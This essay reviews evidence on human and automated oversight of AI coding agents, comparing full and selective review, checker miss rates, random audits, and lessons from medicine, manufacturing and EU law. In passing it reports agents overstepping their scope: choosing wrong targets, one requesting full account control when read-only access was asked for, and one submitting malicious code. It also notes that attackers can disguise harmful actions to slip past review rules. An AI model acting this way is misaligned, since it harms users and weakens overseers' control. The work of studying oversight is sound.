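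*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that models need explicit authority. It tested ten models on pairs of almost identical requests, one authorised and one not. The models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs when nothing distinguished the two, and in 49% when they could see who had written an instruction and what the user was allowed to do. Even then, they failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests.

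Unstated limits are also the best argument for involving the user. Someone who asked for old files to be deleted may know that some of them belong to a colleague, and no checker can apply a rule she hasn't stated. But she can apply it only if the approval prompt shows who owns the files, and a reviewer hired to approve commands may have no more information than the checker. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these actions, so nobody knows how many a user would have stopped.

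### Why the same checker caught 89% in another test

In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them without knowing any unstated limits. In Yang and colleagues' study, most out-of-scope commands would have been fine on a different target. Claude Code's checker missed 11% of the obvious dangers in the trial, 17% of the real overreach in Anthropic's earlier test and 54% of the ambiguous cases.

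The three tests used different versions of the checker, and the last figure comes from only 24 actions, with a plausible range of 35% to 72%. A particular team's miss rate may differ from all of these figures. A team whose agents work on shared systems with vague instructions should expect more misses than the 89% catch rate suggests.

### Judging what a command does

Even a well-informed reviewer cannot judge some commands from their text alone. The command "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it changes, and gives a checker a short report of the effects. If the checker approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

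The system was tested on 102 tasks with harmful tools and on 102 harmless versions with identical requests and commands. When it replaced Claude Code's built-in checker, the share of harmful tasks that ended in damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. It blocked 2% of the harmless versions, compared with 3.9% for the built-in checker. In a separate comparison, a checker that read the whole conversation but didn't see the commands' effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, because the commands looked suspicious and it couldn't tell which ones did damage.

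The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. The system can't take back an email, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run and report what the command tried to send. A hostile program could also run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Wu and colleagues tested only automated checkers, but a list of changed files would probably help a person too.

### Plans or single actions

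Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Each user request sets off about ten actions on average. Many developers also seem to want more control over plans. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing. Autonomy varied much more between developers than between types of work, so a single default won't suit everyone.

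The Anthropic figures cited earlier, that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, are weak evidence that people examine plans more carefully. A plan covers many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If each action had an independent 3% chance of rejection, users would reject 26% of plans with 10 actions and 39% of plans with 16, even if they paid no more attention. To compare how well people catch harmful steps in the two settings, researchers would need to plant such steps in both.

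The scope experiment implies that plan review still has an advantage, because a plan can state limits that the agent and its checker would otherwise have to guess. For example, it can name the branches to delete and say that all others must stay. A plan that says only "remove old branches" leaves them guessing, just as a vague request would. The later commands still need to be checked after the plan is approved, because the agent may depart from it or discover something unexpected.

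### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step.

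That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. An agent that runs without approvals gives its user more to interrupt. A new user who is asked for approval can stop the same mistake by refusing, which doesn't count as an interruption. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't show how many. An interruption can also come too late, because a deletion may take less than a second.

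The agent can stop before acting if it recognises that a request is unclear. In the same study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But agents often guess instead. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of routine operations requests, most of which left something unclear. When the agents acted, they chose a wrong target or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs. They were barely less likely to go ahead when the wording placed the work on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

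## What selective review gains besides saved time

Reviewing fewer actions saves time, and a company may adopt selective review for that reason alone. If reviewers' time were free, an organisation could hire as many trained people as it liked, keep their shifts short and let them spend several minutes on each action. If selective review still prevented more harm than full review under those conditions, it would have a safety benefit besides the time it saves.

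Even with enough reviewers to avoid hurry and queues, full review would still have a weakness, because people miss more of the things they rarely see. If 2% of actions are harmful, each reviewer in a team of a thousand still sees mostly harmless ones.

### Attention to the most serious alerts

Hospital software warns a doctor when a new prescription could react badly with a drug the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect these interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to their severity, while the other displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, according to the summary in *Pharmacists’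 Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the first hospital's system used hard stops, which prevented doctors from overriding the most severe alerts. Ranking alerts is also different from showing fewer of them. A team could get this benefit while still reviewing every agent action, by making the dangerous requests look different or blocking the worst outright.

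A Baltimore hospital came closer to testing selective review when it removed a whole class of alerts. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. These are the results for orders that set off a single alert:

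| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate prescription | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The share of interaction alerts that doctors accepted nearly doubled, but the number they accepted fell by more than half. The higher share may not reflect closer attention, because the earlier figure combines severe and intermediate alerts. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, the results would look about the same. Doctors also didn't accept more of the other alerts, as they should have if fewer interruptions had left them with more attention to spare.

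The hospital changed the number of alerts but not their appearance. All the alerts for an order still popped up in one window, in the same font and colour, when the doctor was trying to sign it. Accepting an alert doesn't necessarily prevent an injury, and a doctor may override one for good reason and monitor the patient more closely.

Later evidence suggests that a "severe" label isn't enough to make people act. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Many of these overrides were probably right, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners produced nearly half of the alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes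 another study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

Reviewers can't be expected to pay closer attention just because they get fewer requests. Most of the remaining requests also have to be worth refusing. If a team can achieve that, reviewers would keep some of this gain in attention even if they had unlimited time, because harmful actions would no longer be rare among those they see. The hospital studies don't demonstrate such a gain, since doctors still overrode about 96% of the interaction alerts that Bayview kept.

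### Two readers for the riskiest mammograms

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which ones need the second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the process had four steps:

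1. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious spots.
4. They recalled women with the highest 1% of scores for more tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

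The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

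| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, but the 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 1.2 times as high, and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit.

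The figures in the last row of the table are the cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers (338 ÷ 420 and 262 ÷ 355). They are hard to interpret because two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have made a woman ill. The evidence that fewer readings did no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that more women benefited.

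It's also unclear whether moving the second readers produced any of the gain, because the AI group's radiologists also had risk scores and highlighted spots. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the rarity effect, hoping that knowing the scores would lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, two radiologists read every examination with AI support. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000, an increase similar to MASAI's for women of the same age. The Spanish study is weaker evidence because it compared these women with earlier patients instead of assigning women to groups at random. But detection rose without any reduction in readings, which suggests that most of MASAI's extra cancers were found because of the AI's help. If radiologists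 had unlimited time, a hospital would have good reason to keep both readers and give them AI support, an arrangement MASAI didn't test.

Every mammogram in the MASAI trial still had at least one human reader, who often disagreed with the software. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group. A comparable arrangement for AI agents would have one person review every action and a second person review the riskiest. The trial therefore supports moving extra reviewers to risky actions, but it doesn't show that any action can safely go ahead without review.

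### When people and AI decide together

Free time also doesn't help if people make worse decisions after seeing an AI's answer than the AI would have made alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by roughly 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone.

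The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, combining them with AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
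| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI, while those who are worse at it overrule its good answers and accept its bad ones. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision.

The pattern holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI on its own, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong, but the main finding matches the one they reached by hand.

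Dividing the work could avoid the loss, though there is little direct evidence that it does. In the 2024 review, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a 95% interval of −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

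Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe in more detail how joint decisions go wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

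The radiologists mistakenly gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight and treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow estimates a 60% chance that this patient has it. The AI predicts 40%. Since the AI's prediction is based on the same image, shadow included, the lower figure should probably make her less confident. But 40% is well above 10%, so she may treat it as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, although correct use of its predictions would have lowered them.

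Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how the radiologists had behaved. For one lung finding, the best policy gave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Even when missed diagnoses were weighted so heavily that the radiologists' time hardly mattered, the policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases. Of all the evidence, this result comes closest to passing the free-time test. However, it is a calculation from experimental data, and it measures accuracy by agreement with five senior radiologists because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

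*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the choice between assisting people and replacing them depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with theirs. When reviewing an agent's commands, a user who knows an unstated limit, such as which files belong to a colleague, can add information the AI lacks. A hired reviewer who reads the same text as an automated checker may add very little.

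Hiding an AI's doubtful answers can prevent some errors but cause others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with no AI, with all of its predictions, or with its wrong predictions and some correct ones hidden. Hiding predictions reduced the harm from following bad advice, but clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide, so a real system would do worse. A team that shows reviewers only some of a checker's warnings should therefore test whether reviewers treat the absence of a warning as approval.

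The rule for combining two decisions can matter more than whether a person takes part. In Anthropic's trial, the testers and the automated checker would together have stopped 90% of the dangerous commands if either could block one. If the testers had been able to overrule the checker instead, and had decided just as they did without it, only the commands that both stopped would have stayed blocked, or 13%. (A tester who saw the checker's warning would probably have refused more often, so 13% is a pessimistic figure.)

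If human review took no time, an organisation could have people review every action without seeing the checker's answer, and let either one block it. As long as people's reviews don't affect the checker, this would stop at least as many harmful actions as the checker alone, although it would also cause more false blocks. Dividing the work between people and the checker is therefore safer than letting a person overrule a better checker, but it doesn't catch more harmful actions than having both check every action independently.

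### What factories learned about inspection

Under full review, a harmful action that a reviewer missed is labeled "approved," just like the harmless ones. The records can't show how many harmful actions were missed unless someone examines some of the actions again. Manufacturers faced a similar problem with defective goods.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Laboratories, popularised acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines a random sample to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military first applied the method to bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet means firing it, so testing all of them would have left none to ship.

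Suppose an inspector tests 50 items and accepts the batch only if none is defective. A batch with 1% defective items passes about 61% of the time, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. A batch with 5% passes about 8% of the time, and a batch with 10% about 0.5% of the time. The method is good at rejecting batches with many defects, but an accepted batch can still contain some.

Inspecting every item is perfect only if inspectors make no mistakes, though a statistics textbook's chapter on *Attribute Sampling Plans* treats it as the ideal that sampling approaches as the sample grows. If 200 items in a batch of 10,000 are defective and an inspector catches 80% of them, 40 get through. The factory's records then show 160 rejected items and 9,840 good ones, with the 40 missed defects counted as good. A careful second look at 500 of the "good" items would find about two defects, enough to reveal that the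 first inspection missed some.

W. Edwards Deming, an influential adviser on quality control, questioned whether partial inspection made economic sense at all. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes his all-or-none rule. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none. In its simplest form, the rule is to inspect everything when

share of items that are defective > cost of inspecting one item ÷ cost of letting one defect through

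and otherwise to inspect nothing. When items are indistinguishable, a check that is worthwhile for one is worthwhile for all. The same comparison gave the threshold of about 0.17% for asking a person about an agent's action, with one-minute checks and 600-minute mistakes.

An agent's actions differ in kind, so a team can apply Deming's rule to each kind separately. If routine edits have a 0.01% chance of being harmful and commands on shared systems have a 3% chance, the team should review all of the commands and none of the edits. This economic case for selective review depends entirely on saving time. If reviewers' time were free, inspection would cost nothing, and under the rule the team should review everything unless false blocks did more damage than the reviews prevented.

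### How large a random audit has to be

It takes a surprisingly large random audit to show that harmful actions are rare. If a share p of the actions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest harmful share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent system that takes a million unreviewed actions a month.

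| Actions audited, none harmful | Harmful share is below, with 95% confidence | Harmful actions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Even if an audit of 300 actions finds no harmful ones, there could still be 10,000 harmful actions a month. Finding one in 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions to about 1.6%, with a best estimate of 0.33%. At ten minutes each, auditing 300 actions takes 50 hours and auditing 3,000 takes 500.

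These limits assume that auditors recognise every harmful action in the sample. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 300 clean actions rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If they were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, the limit would be about 7%. An audit is therefore useful only if it is much more careful than ordinary review. Auditors should see both the command and what it changed, and should ask the user what a vague request meant. Seeded tests can measure how many harmful actions the auditors miss.

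The sample also has to be random. Auditors who pick suspicious-looking actions will find more harm, but they can't use the result to estimate the total. They can sample dangerous kinds of action more heavily if they correct for it by counting each harmful action they find as

1 ÷ (chance that the audit would select it)

If reviewers audit half of all deletions and one in a hundred file edits, they can estimate the total number of harmful actions by counting each harmful deletion they find as 2 and each harmful edit as 100. Platforms do something similar when they sample posts based on views.

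A team that reviews every action can and should run the same audit, because its reviewers miss things too. The knowledge comes from the audit, not from reviewing fewer actions. Selective review frees time for the audit, which is an advantage only because reviewers' time is limited. Skipping 80 half-minute reviews leaves 40 minutes, enough to audit four actions properly.

Under selective review, a team has to audit some of the actions that no person saw. Otherwise, it can't measure what share of the harmful actions its ranking sends to a person.

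An audit offers almost no protection against a single catastrophe. Suppose one of the month's million actions would destroy a company's only copy of its customer records. A random sample of 3,000 actions has a 0.3% chance of including it, and if the sample misses it, the auditors may report a clean month. Even if the sample includes it, the auditors will review it only after the records are gone.

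Even a small share of harmful actions is a serious risk if the damage is large enough. If a disaster costs $10 million, a 0.1% chance of one per action means an average loss of $10,000 per action. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about 3 million audited actions without a disaster. Random audits work for harms that are frequent enough to appear in a sample and small enough for the team to withstand while it learns from them.

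### A quick look at everything or a careful look at a tenth

Cervical screening offers a test of whether reviewing a sample carefully is better than reviewing everything quickly. Screeners examine slides of cells under a microscope, and a missed abnormality can mean a missed chance to prevent cancer. To find such mistakes, a laboratory can fully rescreen a random tenth of the slides judged negative, or quickly recheck all of them.

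The screening programme in Wales chose rapid review. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the programme, laboratories spent about 60 seconds rechecking each slide reported as negative or inadequate. Researchers had found this to be as sensitive to missed abnormalities as rescreening a tenth of the slides at normal speed. When the programme began in 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones already used some form of rapid review. At least two Welsh laboratories tested whether their review worked by planting known abnormal slides among those to be rechecked.

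A brief look at every slide can find more mistakes than a full recheck of a random tenth, because that tenth contains only about a tenth of the mistakes. If the full recheck catches 90% of the mistakes it covers, it finds about 9% of the total. A rapid recheck of every slide finds more than that if it catches just one mistake in ten, and it can take the same amount of time. If a full screening takes ten minutes, rescreening 10 of 100 slides takes 100 minutes, the same as spending a minute on each of the 100.

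This counts against any plan to catch harmful actions by carefully reviewing a random sample, but less against reviewing a well-ranked selection. If the riskiest tenth of slides contained 70% of the mistakes, and a full recheck of that tenth caught 90% of those, it would find 63% of all mistakes. A one-minute look at every slide would have to catch more than 63% to do better. The rapid look was also a second check, since the slides had already been fully examined once. And a trained screener can recognise many abnormal cells at a glance, whereas a dangerous command may look exactly like a safe one.

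Carefully reviewing a random tenth is better for estimating how many mistakes there are, because it misses fewer of the mistakes it covers. But a rapid look can also provide an estimate if it happens before the full screening. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how a Montreal laboratory did this with 51,792 smears between 2006 and 2008. Screeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide, and the laboratory used the results to measure what individual screeners missed. Smears from high-risk patients skipped the rapid look and always went to a pathologist, even when the screener had called them negative.

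In its simplest form, the estimate is

full screener's catch rate = abnormal slides found by both checks ÷ abnormal slides found by the rapid check

If the rapid check finds 40 abnormal slides and the full screener also finds 34 of them, her estimated catch rate is 85%. If she finds 102 abnormal slides in total, she probably missed about 18 out of 120. This estimate doesn't require either check to be perfect, but the full screener must not know what the rapid check found.

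A team could use the same method for an agent's actions. An automated checker could examine all of them while people reviewed them separately, and experts could decide which flagged actions were harmful. The estimate would be too high if the checker and the reviewers tended to miss the same actions. They are likely to do so when a routine command is aimed at the wrong target and breaks a limit the user never stated. The team would still need to ask users about a random sample of the actions both had allowed.

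## When a person should still review every action

Some actions still need a person's approval first, because random audits can't prevent a rare mistake that nobody can undo, such as a large payment to the wrong account.

The advantage of reviewing every action, rather than a selection, is that reviewers don't need to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Testing long sequences of actions thoroughly is also too expensive for most organisations, so someone has to judge the agent's actions while it works. A rule for selecting risky actions can miss unforeseen failures, just as tests can, because people write it with known failures in mind. An attacker who learns the rule can also disguise a harmful action as one that doesn't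 need review.

Some hospital evidence also seems to favour checking everything, but the checks may not explain the difference in errors. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. Of the 35 units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that double-checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that had no double checks. Checking some drugs is unlikely to cause more errors than checking none, so units with many errors may have introduced the checks in response.

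### Ten bank transfers and 2,000 file edits

Suppose one agent proposes ten bank transfers a day and another makes 2,000 file edits. Assume that a proper check takes 6.4 minutes, the average time nurses took to double-check medicines in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021). Assume also that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong actions and that their time costs $1 a minute. The error rates and losses here are also assumptions.

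| | Ten transfers | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss from each wrong action | $50,000 | $10 |
| Average daily loss without review | $500 | $200 |
| Loss that review prevents | $400 | $160 |
| Cost of review | $64 | $12,800 |

Reviewing the transfers would pay for itself even if reviewers caught only 13% of the wrong ones. Reviewing the edits would take 27 people working eight hours without a break, and would cost 80 times the losses it prevented. Even flawless review at only 14.4 seconds per edit would cost $480 a day and prevent $200 in losses.

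The $10 loss applies only if the team can undo a bad edit cheaply. A person should therefore review edits to files that control payments or live servers, and changes to what the agent may access, just as they would review the transfers. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automated checker caught the attempt, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

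Ten transfers a day won't overload a reviewer, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see an error only about once every 100 working days. People miss rare things even when they aren't busy, so the team should plant wrong transfers among the real ones. Planting one a week gives about 50 tests a year. If she catches 40 of those, her true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%.

Full review also makes sense when a team has no reliable way to rank actions by risk, since reviewing a random selection would probably stop far less harm. Teams usually lack such a ranking for a new deployment, because nobody has seen how the agent fails in that setting. Reviewing everything for the first few weeks gives the team examples it can use to build one. Experts should re-examine some of the approved actions, or the examples will include only the mistakes that reviewers noticed. If the agent would take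 thousands of actions a day, the team can give it fewer tasks at first so that reviewers can keep up.

For review to work, an overseer needs both the understanding to see when to intervene and the control to do so, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Someone who reviews transfers, for example, should know the company's suppliers and be able to hold a payment past its deadline without asking her manager. In July 2026, a human maintainer of a public software project refused an AI agent's malicious code, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* warns that the margin in several such cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

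### When two people check the same thing

Children's hospitals have long required a second nurse to check many medicines before the first nurse gives them. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at one such hospital, and recorded whether each double check was independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer herself. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the expected dose.

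The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed about 94% of these checks, 3,296 of them primed and 36 independent. But the double-checked doses weren't significantly less likely to involve an error. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Thirty-six checks are too few to show how well independent checking works, and other research doesn't settle the question. According to IVTeam, a website about intravenous therapy, a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

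Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the ones nurses checked alone. If nurses picked doses that looked unusual, this supports selective review by people who know the work. But the nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful, which could explain the lower odds.

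*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how primed checks become normal. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the wards lacked the staff and time for two full checks. Many of the medicines were also familiar, and one nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

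One reason to keep two checks independent is that they catch more errors. If two people each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second person accepts the first one's answer nine times out of ten, 18.4% get past both, barely better than the 20% that one person would miss alone. To keep the checks separate, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order. She should look at her colleague's check only after finishing her own.

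An ordinary approval prompt primes the reviewer by showing her the agent's answer and asking whether to go ahead. For a bank transfer, she could instead open the invoice and the company's own record of the supplier, then enter the amount and account number before the software shows her the agent's version. If the two entries differ, the software holds the payment. She needs the supplier record because a forged invoice could mislead her and the agent in the same way.

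Disagreeing with the agent shouldn't take more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. If the reviewer of a bank transfer always enters the amount herself, approving saves her no work, though the experiment didn't test that arrangement. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a team may want to consider attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers.

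### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, so selective review could meet its oversight requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Full review might not meet these requirements if the reviewer just clicks through every prompt.

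Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to full review in its rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) says the rule is needed because a wrong match has serious consequences, and it allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. Article 14 doesn't define "separately", so an organisation that wants an independent check should keep the second person from seeing the first person's conclusion.

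These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields that include biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market or in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under the rules, but one that only edits a programmer's files normally wouldn't.

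It's also unclear how anyone will test whether oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it when they should takes something like a seeded test, in which problems are planted deliberately.

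### Who answers for an approved action

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a person's approval can itself cause harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found little evidence that people could do what these documents expected of them. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they frequently did so to detain people whose scores supported release.

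Green argues that human approval makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and shifts the blame from the leaders who adopted it to frontline staff with little power over it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, worried about errors and bias in a risk score used in sentencing, but allowed its use on condition that judges kept their discretion. Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show that any human oversight of it works, and win public approval before using it. The evidence comes mostly from systems that make predictions about people rather than agents that carry out commands. Even so, an organisation that relies on approvals to make its agents safe should be able to show what share of bad actions its reviewers catch.

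*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this criticism. In its experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some from one that favoured men and Germans, and the rest decided alone. The researchers warned those using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as much as others followed the fair AI's. People who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among people advised by the fair AI, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men.

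The professionals did use their own judgment, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They had chosen between strangers for a few euros, so people deciding who gets a real job or loan might behave differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

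Defenders of human approval can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. If an agent turns down a loan application, a named approver must answer to the applicant for the decision and can consider facts the agent didn't have. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with non-discrimination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a food ration shop that used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. When the system denied someone food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

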